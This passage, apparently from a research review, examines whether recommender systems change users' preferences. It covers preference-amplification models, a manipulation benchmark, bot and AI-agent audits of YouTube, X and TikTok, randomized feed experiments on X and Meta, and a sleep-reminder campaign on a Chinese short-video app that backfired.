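Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), researchers at Facebook and Harvard, took the older approach of specifying how users change. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, they study a system that scores each item and converts the score into a predicted chance that the user will like it. They assume that a user likes an item with a positive score slightly more than the system predicts, and an item with a negative score slightly less. The assumed gap is largest at moderate scores and fades as opinions become firm.

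With a middling sensitivity of 0.5, when the system predicts a 62% chance that a user will like a video, her true chance is 79%. Once the system raises its prediction to 79%, her true chance is 85%, and the prediction never catches up. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the variety of items, the system's estimate of the user's tastes becomes more extreme at every step. The only stable point would be a user with no leanings at all, and any small leaning moves the system away from it. In simulations, including some with film and song ratings, the chance of liking each item moved towards 0 or 1.

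The proof shows what follows if people behave this way, but not whether they do. The assumption is also strong, because it ties what a user likes to the system's current score. In this model, a system can make someone like an item more just by raising its score for that item.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommendations, with about 37,000 people in each group. For everyone included, borderline nudity made up more than 25% of the videos they saw over a week. Facebook cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for one group. That group saw less and less of this content over the three weeks, and its interactions with all content rose by up to 2%. The result suggests that these people had been getting more of the material than they wanted. It doesn't show that the earlier recommendations had increased their preference for it, because nobody measured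 how either group responded to the same videos afterwards.

### A benchmark for manipulation

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, offer a way to compare recommendation algorithms on simulated users. Their benchmark, Mirror, first shows each user every item on its own and treats the chance of a click as her initial preference. The items with the highest chances are her favourites. A *Manipulation Score* then compares a recommended list with one ordered by her initial preferences:

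$$\exp\left(\max\left\{\frac{F_0 - F}{F_0 + F},\,0\right\} + \max\left\{\frac{C - C_0}{C + C_0},\,0\right\}\right)$$

*F* is the share of clicks on favourites, *C* is the click rate, and the subscript 0 marks values for the list ordered by initial preferences. A score of 1 means no manipulation. If a new order reduces the favourites' share from 80% to 60% and raises the click rate from 20% to 25%, the score is about 1.29. The second measure, *Preference Shift*, compares a user's ranked favourites before and after a series of recommendations. It runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common.

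The Manipulation Score can detect presentation tricks that don't change people's lasting preferences. In one of the benchmark's examples, people choose between a fast, expensive journey and a slow, cheap one. Adding a third journey that is slightly slower and more expensive than the cheap one makes the cheap one look better, and some people choose it over their original favourite. Zhu and colleagues define manipulation as a change in preference that also benefits the platform, but the score rises if either the preference change or the benefit increases, so an algorithm that merely ranks badly can appear manipulative.

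Preference Shift is closer to the user-learning effect, and its results show why a baseline matters. In a test with a user model fitted to logs from NetEase, a games company, a system trained to maximize clicks produced a shift of 0.77, and one that always ranked items by users' initial preferences produced 0.65. Only 0.12 of the first system's shift therefore came from pursuing clicks rather than serving people's original tastes, although the raw figure would make either system look highly manipulative.

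Zhu and colleagues ran their test on simulated users fitted to real people's clicks, and concluded that "real users can be manipulated". The fitted model predicts future clicks from past ones, so its predictions change whenever a simulated user clicks. In the original logs, a click may have revealed a taste the person already had, and the benchmark would count that as a shift too.

### Recent work with real data

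Netflix has come closest to applying a model of this kind to real users. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* also assumes a choice rule, uses a network to turn viewing histories into preferences, and simulates other recommenders. It estimates that viewing would fall by 4% under the kind of algorithm Netflix used about ten years earlier, and by 12% if Netflix recommended the most popular titles to everyone. But the study's eight-arm experiment did not test whether people's tastes change as the model predicts.

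Other researchers have checked simulated users against live A/B tests. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares simulators of shoppers using 64,729 sessions from a large Asian e-commerce platform. The simulator trained with the paper's new method came closest to reproducing the effect of a policy change in a live test. The comparison covers shopping behaviour such as clicks, not changes in taste. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compares simulated users with 55 real A/B tests but leaves lasting changes in preference to future work. It says these changes matter most when engineers use a simulator to train systems that influence people over time.

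None of these tests compares a predicted change in preference with a measured one. The Kuaishou data would allow a partial check: train a model on the ordinary feed and have it predict how the same people respond to random videos. But 17 days is a short time for tastes to change. A platform that runs a long experiment could do a better test by training the model on logs from before the experiment and recording its forecast of how the two groups will differ. After several months, random probes in both groups would show whether the forecast was right.

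## The case for measuring from outside the company

Most of the tests described so far need the company's cooperation, and companies have reasons to be careful about which tests they run and publish. Evidence that a recommender had changed what millions of people want would interest regulators and journalists as well as researchers. The slides about Google's Melting Pot changes, for instance, became public through an antitrust case.

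In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) write that experiments run by platforms are the best way to identify causes, but are rare and happen at the platform's discretion. Companies treat their algorithms and user logs as trade secrets, so outside auditors usually have only *black-box access*: they can feed inputs to a system and record its outputs. Auditors can create bot accounts, ask users to donate copies of their data, or recruit users for an experiment. Only an experiment on real people can show that a system changed someone's preferences, though bots and donated data help to interpret the results.

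### Bots that watch what real people watched

In a sock-puppet audit, automated accounts act as users and record what the system shows them. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that real users' activity does not obscure the results, so auditors can see the algorithm's baseline behaviour. But a baseline doesn't show how much difference the algorithm makes. Suppose a bot follows YouTube's recommendations and ends up watching mostly far-right videos. A person with the same starting tastes might have watched just as many without any recommendations.

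Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built this comparison into an audit. They selected 125 viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. The selection included many more heavy viewers of far-right videos than a random sample would. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos as the real person, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one always played the top video in the sidebar, one played a random video from the sidebar's top 30, and one played a random video from the homepage's top 15.

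The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for people who watched mainly centrist news and grew with the number of far-right videos in their histories. Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored the politics of each channel on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 more would widen it by about half to three-quarters of a standard deviation. They conclude that the recommender, if anything, moderated what people watched, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

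Hosseinmardi and colleagues also looked at bursts of viewing. People who watch several far-right videos in quick succession tend to watch more of them later, and earlier work could not establish whether the person or the recommender was responsible. Bots that had the same burst in their history and then followed the recommendations generally watched less partisan videos than the person did. The researchers infer that a burst signals a change in the person's preferences, since the recommender did not respond by promoting more such videos.

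Bots cannot show where such a change came from, because they have no preferences for recommendations to alter. Experiments with them can measure how the policy responds to different states *S*, but not *U*. The bot that copied a person replayed the choices of someone who may have used YouTube for years. If YouTube had given her a taste for far-right videos in 2018, that taste would count as her own in the study. The recommender could have created the taste and still, in 2022, have offered her milder videos than the ones she chose.

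Bots are better suited to measuring how long a user's past viewing affects recommendations. In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots watch 30 videos from the history of a far-right viewer and then switch to the history of a centrist one. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist viewer's. The homepage became neutral on average at about the same point but still included a few far-right videos after 90. When bots watched 120 videos from the far-right history before switching, the homepage adjusted more slowly, while the sidebar adjusted as quickly as before.

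This kind of measurement could help with the post-period of a long experiment, when the system's recommendations still reflect the groups' different histories. If tests with bots showed that this effect fades after 30 videos, an analyst could ignore the first 30 and attribute most of the remaining difference to the users. Hosseinmardi and colleagues do not propose this use. Their bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjusted.

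Auditors want bots that behave more like people than scripted ones do, so Morosini and colleagues had AI agents run 1,120 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) for 24 days, starting with the US election in November 2024. Each agent had a written persona describing its background and politics. It read the posts in its feed and decided whether to like them, follow their authors, open the replies or move on. Eighty accounts shared each persona, and the researchers randomly varied the age, gender or location that X could see. Across more than 200,000 post views, X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed. The displayed age, gender and location had little effect on average, although they appeared to matter for some personas.

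The persona never changes, so any systematic difference between accounts that share one must come from X's response to what it can observe about them. It also means that nothing the agent reads can change its tastes. If an auditor let the persona change as the agent reads, the audit would measure how a language model responds to a long feed, and the auditor would have to assume that people respond the same way.

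Findings from bots can also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier audits of the platform, one of them more than three and a half years old. The earlier audits found that following a creator affected the feed most, but the new one found that watch time did. The feeds of two bots that behaved identically at the same time were now only 10% similar on average, compared with 35% in the oldest audit. With so much variation between identical accounts, an auditor needs many bots to tell an effect from chance.

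TikTok also banned five of the bots during the audit and 15 more after it. In Italy, it banned bots so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit there. When Mosnar and colleagues requested TikTok's data on the bots, most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website, so TikTok's recommender may never have used those likes and follows.

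### Viewing histories that users donate

European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) describes a system that helps TikTok users request their data, anonymize it and pass it to researchers. The files record which videos a person saw, how long they watched and what they liked. They contain real behaviour over long periods, which bots cannot supply, but they don't record why TikTok showed each video.

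Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, tried to infer why TikTok recommended each video, using the first 1,000 recommendations in 220 people's histories. They labelled a video "exploit" if it had a visible link to the person's earlier behaviour, for example if it shared a hashtag with one of the last 50 videos and the person had liked that video or watched it to the end. They labelled the rest "explore". These rules labelled slightly more than half of the videos "exploit". When they shuffled the videos between users, which should remove personalization, the rules still labelled about 20% "exploit". Allowing for this noise, they estimate that TikTok exploits known interests in 30% to 50% of its recommendations.

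Treating the remaining videos as exploration traffic and using them as probes would be a mistake. The "explore" label means only that the researchers could see no link. TikTok may have chosen the video because people with similar histories enjoyed it, and the file contains no propensities to check this against. Suppose TikTok filled one slot in a hundred at random and half of all videos had the "explore" label. Even if every random video had that label, only 2% of the labelled videos would be random. If people watched more of the "explore" videos over time, the reason could be better targeting rather than a change in their preferences.

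The files could become much more useful if companies marked the slots they filled at random and gave their propensities. If TikTok did this, people could donate probes along with the rest of their history, and researchers could compare a person's responses to random cooking clips in January and June without access to TikTok's systems. This is an inference from how probes work, and Vombatkere and colleagues do not suggest it.

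Donated histories also lose material over time. About 800,000 of the 4.9 million videos in the original collection had no description because their creators had deleted the videos or made their accounts private before the researchers looked them up. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) avoided this around Germany's 2025 election by using bots that saved each post as the platform recommended it.

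### Seven weeks on X

In 2023, X let its users choose between a "For you" feed, in which an algorithm selects and orders posts, and a "Following" feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this setting to run a randomized experiment without X's cooperation. The polling company YouGov recruited active X users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds for about seven weeks and offered $2.50 to those who stayed on their assigned feed and returned for a second survey. 4,965 people completed the experiment.

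Before the study began, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one that turns the algorithm on for people who did not have it and one that turns it off for people who did. The table gives averages for the four groups at the end of the study.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
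|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities typical of Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on moved opinions to the right on all three political questions, including views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change measurably.

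Turning the algorithm off had almost no effect, moving the same index 0.02 standard deviations to the right. The reported *p*-value of 0.45 implies a confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. This interval excludes a leftward shift as large as the rightward shift in the other experiment, so a small sample does not explain the difference.

In most studies of behaviour in a feed, better targeting can change what people do without changing the people themselves. The survey avoids this problem because everyone answered the same questions, whatever X had inferred about them. The difference in political opinions between the groups is therefore a user-learning effect in the broad sense used here, measured relative to the chronological feed. But people answered while they were still using their assigned feed, so some of the shift may reflect what they had read that week and might have faded if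 they had stopped using X.

Surveys also capture things that logs miss. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study that found X's algorithm favours posts that conflict with users' stated values. The researchers suggest this may happen because people reply to posts they dislike. A log would record those replies as engagement, and an analyst could mistake users' growing irritation with such posts for a growing preference for them.

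#### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues partly attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. At the start, 784 participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts from news organizations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one, while posts from political activists made up 27.3% and 21.5%.

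People who switched to the algorithmic feed started to follow more conservative activists, whose posts also appear in the chronological feed. After seven weeks, conservative accounts' share of posts in the chronological feed was nine percentage points higher for people who had used the algorithm than for people who had not, a relative increase of 60%. No such difference existed before the experiment. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of using it is therefore still influenced by it through the accounts she follows.

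The list also makes it hard to separate the user's preferences from the system's effects. The user decides whom to follow, but X stores each follow and uses it to choose what she sees next. If she reads more conservative posts a year later, the accounts she followed may be the reason, even if her tastes haven't changed since then.

The asymmetry could also arise because participants had chosen their original feed themselves. Those who started with the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and more of them used X for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could make people both choose the chronological feed and respond differently to the algorithm. The philosopher Belén Laspra raises the same concern in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows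 X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert reactions.

In the same collection, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the effect seems to come from engagement and amplification rather than direct persuasion. On this view, the algorithm promotes whatever attracts reactions. In the United States in 2023 that content was more conservative, but in another country the algorithm might favour the left. The experiment cannot test this because it covers one platform in one summer. It also provides little evidence about occasional users, whom the researchers excluded and expect to be less affected.

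In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, communication scholar Judith Möller calls the experiment very carefully conducted but says it does not show that media content can fundamentally alter political attitudes. She also finds it striking that people who had to change feeds dropped out more often. Their dropout rate was 22.7%, compared with 20.9% for the others. Chance could plausibly produce that difference (*p* = 0.077), and the researchers' checks indicate that dropout does not explain their results.

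Seven weeks is long for an outside experiment but short compared with the time people spend on a platform. One of the study's researchers told PsyPost (2026) that people have used algorithmic feeds for years, while researchers can rarely observe them for more than a couple of weeks. In the table, people new to the algorithm gave answers after seven weeks that were close to those of people who had been using it all along, which would fit an effect that levels off early. But the two groups had chosen different feeds to begin with, so their similar answers may be a coincidence.

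### The Meta experiment and the reranked feed

The experiment on X seems to contradict a larger one on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (2023), academics working with Meta, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some users. These users saw different posts, but over three months the researchers detected no effect on several political attitudes (summarized in Clementson, 2026, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*).

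Gauthier and colleagues point out that the Meta study tested only the effect of turning the algorithm off. Turning it off on X also made no difference. But the X study suggests that the algorithm may have influenced attitudes before it was turned off, so the Meta result alone does not show that the algorithm had no influence.

Critics of the Meta study focus on the company's role. Michael Wagner, who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, titled his commentary in *Science* "Independence by permission". In a later letter to the journal, Bagchi and colleagues argued that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election, so the experiment's "normal" feed was not the one people usually had. If those changes made the algorithmic feed milder, the experiment would have understated the difference between the feeds. Independent researchers have less control over the algorithm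 than the company does. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have changed its algorithm during their study without their knowing.

Both experiments also leave out the algorithm's effect on what people post. Clementson argues that people who write posts learn from the ranking what spreads, which gradually changes the posts available to all users. This is a form of interference, in which one user's treatment affects another user's outcome. If thousands of people write angrier posts because the algorithm promotes them, those posts reach both groups, so comparing the groups misses the effect, however long the experiment runs.

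In a third experiment, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed the ranking without any help from the platform. They asked people to install a browser extension that rearranged their X feed as it loaded. The extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up for some people and down for others. In ten days, this shifted people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier and colleagues found no such change after seven weeks, perhaps because X's own two feeds differ in many ways, while the extension targeted the posts most likely to affect hostility.

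Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that the method overcame a challenge that had seemed insurmountable. The method might also let outsiders obtain exploration traffic. An extension that can move posts could presumably also insert them, drawing one at random from a fixed pool and recording the propensity. Researchers could give two groups different rankings for months, then insert the same random posts into both groups' feeds and compare how people respond. None of the experiments described here did this. Such an extension would work only in a desktop browser. Even with extra pay, only about 13% of those who completed the first survey on X ran the simpler extension that recorded their feeds.

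### Why comparing people's own choices fails

Many platforms let people turn personalization off. Comparing those who do with those who don't would be convenient if it worked, because researchers wouldn't have to assign anyone to a group. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022) tested this idea on Twitter in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, using four features for which the company already had randomized experiments.

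In each experiment, a control group never had the feature. The treatment group had it by default but could opt out, and between 1% and 10% did. The randomized comparison is between the whole treatment group and the control group. The comparison based on people's own choices is within the treatment group, between those who kept the feature and those who opted out.

Comparing people who keep a feature with those who opt out can give a very different result from comparing randomized groups. Suppose 95% of people would keep a personalized timeline, and they would spend 22 minutes a day on Twitter with it and 20 without it. The other 5% are keen users who would opt out and spend 40 minutes a day with or without it. The treatment group then averages 22.9 minutes and the control group 21. Dividing the 1.9-minute difference by the 95% who kept the timeline gives the correct effect of two extra minutes.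 Comparing people who kept it with those who opted out gives 22 minus 40, or 18 fewer minutes.

Milli and colleagues found errors of this kind for personalized timelines, push notifications and emails. The randomized experiments showed that all three increased the time people spent on Twitter, while the comparisons of people's own choices suggested that these features reduced it. For the fourth feature, a filter that hides low-quality notifications, the comparison got the direction right but overstated the reduction in how often users blocked strangers by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

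Statistical adjustment did not solve the problem. The researchers had up to twelve facts about each account, such as its age, number of followers and privacy settings. One method used these facts to estimate each person's probability of keeping the feature, then weighted people by that probability. This resembles the importance weighting used with exploration logs, but here the probabilities were estimates. The weighted groups looked alike on almost all of the twelve facts, yet the results were wrong because people had opted out for reasons the facts did not capture.

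Milli and colleagues describe this as a "Catch-22". Platforms give people control partly because no model can fully describe what they want, but a comparison of their choices is reliable only if researchers can describe everything that influences both the choice and the outcome. In a study of preference change, the missing information would be the preferences themselves. Someone may turn off a personalized feed because she dislikes how her tastes are changing, and she would then appear in the data as someone the system had not affected.

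### What the law lets researchers see

Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, outside researchers vetted by a national regulator can request data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must use the data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health, or how well platforms reduce those risks. Detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Their recitals give examples of what researchers may request, including records of what individual users saw, the data used to personalize recommendations and the results of A/B tests.

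The examples do not include propensities, but a researcher could argue that the law covers them because they are part of how a recommender selects content. However, a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if it does not have the data or if providing it would expose trade secrets. Many firms do not log propensities, so they could often truthfully say they do not have the data.

The results of an A/B test may also lack the detail that a study of preferences needs. A summary might show that viewing rose by 2% in the treated group, but the treatment-and-probe design requires records of which person saw which random video and how she responded to later ones. Researchers would have to ask for the underlying log and show that they can protect the people in it. The right also covers only data, so it would help at a company that already keeps a long holdout or fills some slots at random,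 but it does not require any company to start doing either.

Outsiders who collect their own data depend on different permissions. Platforms' terms of service often forbid bots. Morosini and colleagues relied on a 2018 US court decision, worked with a law clinic and kept their bots from posting. Mosnar and colleagues argue that platforms should have a way to exempt legitimate audits from these bans.

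### Consent

Companies usually run experiments without asking each user, and Kuaishou inserted its random videos without users' knowledge. Milli and colleagues trace much of the criticism of this practice to a Facebook experiment, published in 2014, that altered people's news feeds to see whether more positive or negative posts would affect their moods. They had hoped that comparing people's own choices might avoid the problem, but their results suggest that it can't.

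Recruited users can consent, as they did in the X experiment, where both feeds were also available to anyone on the platform. But requiring consent reduces the sample and may make it less typical. YouGov contacted 13,265 people to obtain 4,965 complete responses, whereas LinkedIn could place about 50 million members in one arm of its experiment on ads. People who know they are in a study may also behave differently, as Möller notes, but this affects both groups and so matters less when comparing them.

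Another difficulty is that an experiment on preferences can succeed only by changing what some participants think or want. They can leave the study at any time, but leaving may not undo the change. On X, turning the algorithm off did not return people's opinions to where they might have been without it. A consent form for a longer experiment would need to say that the effects may last. It could also say that the treatment is the feed X gives most users by default, without asking them.

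## Did the user change, or did the system learn more about the user?

People who finished a cooking clip last month are more likely than others to finish one this month. The first clip may have given them a taste for cooking videos, or they may have finished it because they already liked cooking. Economists know this problem from the labour market, and Heckman (1981) set out the two explanations in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*. *State dependence* means that an experience changes how a person behaves later. *Heterogeneity* means that people differ in lasting ways that the researcher has not measured. When past behaviour predicts future behaviour only because of such differences, Heckman calls the link "spurious" state dependence.

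Finishing one clip can be strongly linked to finishing the next even when nobody's taste changes. Suppose half of an app's users are cooks, who finish 40% of cooking clips, and half are football fans, who finish 10%. Of every 100 people who see a cooking clip, 20 cooks and five fans finish it. Those 25 people are mostly cooks, so they will finish 34% of the next cooking clips they see, while the other 75 people will finish 22%. An analyst could easily mistake the 12-point gap for evidence that the first clip had changed people's tastes.

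Statisticians first encountered this problem when studying accidents. They wanted to know whether having one accident makes a person more likely to have another, or whether some people are accident-prone from the start. Heckman credits Bates and Neyman (1951) with showing that answering this question requires a record of each person's history. Earlier researchers had tried and failed to answer it using only counts of how many accidents different people had.

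*Teenage Participation in Economic Activities* explains true state dependence by comparing a young person who has had an experience with an otherwise identical one who has not. Random exposure creates two groups that are otherwise identical on average. If the app shows the first clip to a random half of its users, both halves will finish 25% of later cooking clips unless seeing that first clip had an effect.

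Suppose the people who got the clip finish 28%. Heterogeneity can't explain the gap, but a recommender also retains information from past interactions, so the app may have changed rather than its users. Everyone's taste for cooking clips may have risen by three points. Or the app may have learned from the clip who the cooks are and started picking better clips for them, so that cooks finish 46% and fans still finish 10%. A later clip drawn at random would distinguish these cases, because people would finish it 28% of the time if their tastes had changed and 25% if only the app's information had.

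### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

This ambiguity arose in 2022 at one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the app's campaign to discourage late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, generally under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to go to sleep.

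The app ranks videos by a personalized score. From 29 April to 6 May, it added a fixed bonus to the reminders' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear without guaranteeing it, and it ended for each user once one reminder had appeared. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. In the boosted group, 18.48% received a reminder, compared with 2.26% in the control group, where the ordinary ranking sometimes selected one.

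The campaign backfired. While it ran, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Luo and colleagues then followed both groups for eight more weeks. The table gives the differences from a weekly version of the analysis, in which the initial effects are slightly smaller. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.8 percentage points for late-night use and 0.9 for total use.

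| | Campaign week | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 6 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +4.8% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | +0.9% | +0.4% |

The rise in late-night use is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups had used the app almost equally in the week before the campaign, and even in week 8 the gap was nearly four standard errors. The lasting rise in total use is much less certain, since the estimates for weeks 1 to 6 are all close to the edge of their margins of error and those for weeks 7 and 8 are within them.

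People who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign showed no rise in total use. Their late-night use was about 2% lower in the boosted group, which is weak evidence that the reminder worked as intended for some of them.

### What the app may have learned

Luo and colleagues conclude that some viewers already wanted more celebrity content than they were getting. If an app underestimates someone's interest in a category, it rarely shows that category and so collects few responses that could correct the mistake. The campaign acted as "forced exploration". Viewers responded to the reminder, and the app began to show them more celebrity content. In Heckman's terms, this was heterogeneity, because the viewers' tastes already differed before the campaign helped the app detect them.

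In their model, θ is the share of celebrity content that would suit a group of viewers best, and *m*₀ is the app's current estimate of it, which is also the share it serves. New responses move the estimate to

$$m = (1-\omega)\,m_0 + \omega\,\theta, \qquad \omega = \frac{\tau}{\tau_m + \tau}$$

Here τ measures how informative the responses are, and τₘ measures how certain the app's earlier estimate was. Changing the policy has a downside, so the app acts on the new estimate only if it differs from the old one by more than a threshold.

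Suppose celebrity videos make up 2% of the feed, 10% would be ideal and the threshold is one percentage point. If routine responses give an ω of 0.05, the estimate rises by 0.4 points and the app changes nothing. If the campaign raises ω to 0.25, the estimate rises by two points. The app then doubles the category's share to 4% and keeps it there after the campaign ends.

The boosted group's feed did change. Luo and colleagues sorted videos into 38 categories and measured how often each had appeared alongside celebrity content in fans' feeds before the campaign. Categories that had appeared alongside it more often gained more in the boosted group's recommendations. But the share of celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 1.5% in the campaign week and 0.6% afterwards, while the share of games rose by 3.9% in both periods, from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%.

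The time of day might explain part of this pattern. The app takes the hour into account when it scores videos. If it tends to show more games at night, people who stay up later will see more games even if the app has learned nothing new about them. The published shares cover whole days, so they can't rule this out, but comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would.

Luo and colleagues also expected the largest effects among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the app would be least certain about them. They divided users into five groups by earlier exposure and found that celebrity content's share rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the second and third groups, and by less in the others, but none of the differences between groups is statistically significant. When they looked only at the first 20 videos of each day, the share fell slightly in the two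 lowest groups.

### Could one video do this?

If the reminders caused the whole rise, it must have come from the roughly 16% of users who got one because of the bonus. Luo and colleagues estimate that total use rose by 13.5% among these users and late-night use by 93%. A typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day on the app, so a 13.5% rise would mean that a clip lasting less than thirty seconds added about 15 minutes of use a day.

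The 93% figure exaggerates the change in these people's habits. It compares their gain with an average over all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night during the campaign. Compared with the average among users who did open it at night, the same gain is about 60%. Heavier night users had more chances to get a reminder, so the people who got one probably used the app at night more than most. If so, the percentage would be smaller still.

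That is still a large effect for one video, since the app serves a typical user about 400 videos a day, or 3,200 over the eight-day campaign. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the effects look unusually large for such a small change to the feed, and take this as a sign that the recommender itself adapted.

Their explanation, though, relies on a model in which the app combines many responses from a group of similar viewers. If it did, similar viewers in the control group should also have received better recommendations, which would have reduced the gap between the groups. Luo and colleagues argue that such spillovers were limited, partly because each person's feed depends mainly on that person's own history. But then the app had to learn about each person's taste from a single boosted response.

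A chain reaction could resolve this. Someone who watches the reminder to the end may get another celebrity clip, and watching that one may bring several more. Recommenders can react this quickly. In the YouTube audit with bots, about 30 videos were enough to change the sidebar's recommendations. The reminder would then only need to start the process. But viewers would also have seen many more videos of the same kind, so their tastes would have had more opportunity to change.

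### Why a change in taste remains possible

After 6 May, the app ranked videos by the same rule for everyone, so the following weeks resembled the post-period of a long experiment. As in any post-period with personalization, the remaining gap combined what the app had learned about users with any change in the users themselves. The experiment cannot show how much came from each.

Luo and colleagues use indirect evidence to argue that the app's learning was the main cause. They expect the effects of persuasion or novelty to fade once the campaign ends. But an acquired taste or a habit of staying up late could last for weeks. And the effect on late-night use did fade, by about three-quarters between the campaign week and week 8.

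The changes in the feed don't settle the question either. A recommender responds to what people watch, whether they have always liked it or only recently started to. If the campaign had given viewers a new interest in games, the app would have detected it and recommended more games.

Luo and colleagues therefore examined the share of recommended videos that people chose to play. This share rose slightly in nearly every category, and the rise was not clearly larger in categories related to celebrity content, which is evidence against the idea that the reminders simply advertised celebrities. Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to the app picking better videos within each category. But people who had become more interested in the app's short videos in general would also play a larger share of them in every category.

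They say they cannot fully exclude a stronger general connection to the platform, but they consider it unlikely to be the main explanation, partly because people did not watch more live streams. That evidence is weak, because the weekly analysis gives a 95% confidence interval for live streams in the campaign week that runs from a fall of 2.0% to a rise of 3.1%. Live viewing could therefore have risen as much as total use did.

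Daytime viewing would be more informative. A feed that suits people better should increase afternoon viewing too, unless the app learned only what they like at night. A habit of staying up late would mainly affect viewing at night. If 15% of all viewing was between 1 and 5 a.m., the increase in those hours would explain the whole rise in total use during the campaign. Luo and colleagues withhold some usage figures for confidentiality and do not report daytime use separately.

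The app almost certainly learned more about its users, since recommenders adapt to what people watch, but the share of the effect due to this learning is unknown. A Freeze design could have estimated it. The app would have stopped updating its model of half of the boosted users when the campaign began, so any lasting rise among them would have come from the users themselves.

The experiment is another reason to measure taste with random probes when using exploration logs, since one inserted video may change a person's ordinary feed for weeks.

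### When people's ratings follow the system's

Researchers could ask people what they like instead of inferring it from their viewing. But many systems display a predicted rating for each item, and these predictions influence the ratings people give.

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, asked people to rate films they had already rated. Without a prediction, people gave much the same ratings as before. When the researchers showed a "prediction" one point above or below the earlier rating, people's new ratings tended to move towards it. Users could still detect when a system was manipulating its predictions. They were rating the films from memory, so the prediction may have affected how they remembered a film more than how much they liked it.

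Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues collected ratings immediately after people had watched or read something new, so that the ratings didn't depend on recall. They described three experiments in the workshop volume *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, 2011) and published them in a journal as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013).

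The analysis of the first experiment included 206 people who watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers told some of them that a recommender expected them to rate it 1.5, and others that it expected 4.5, but both numbers were invented. Among people who saw the number before the episode, the average rating was 2.78 with the low number and 3.48 with the high one. The difference is 0.71 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a psychology experiment.

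Showing the number after the episode had much the same effect, with averages of 2.88 and 3.43. A number shown then could not have changed how much people enjoyed the episode, so Adomavicius and colleagues infer that it affects people while they are deciding on a rating.

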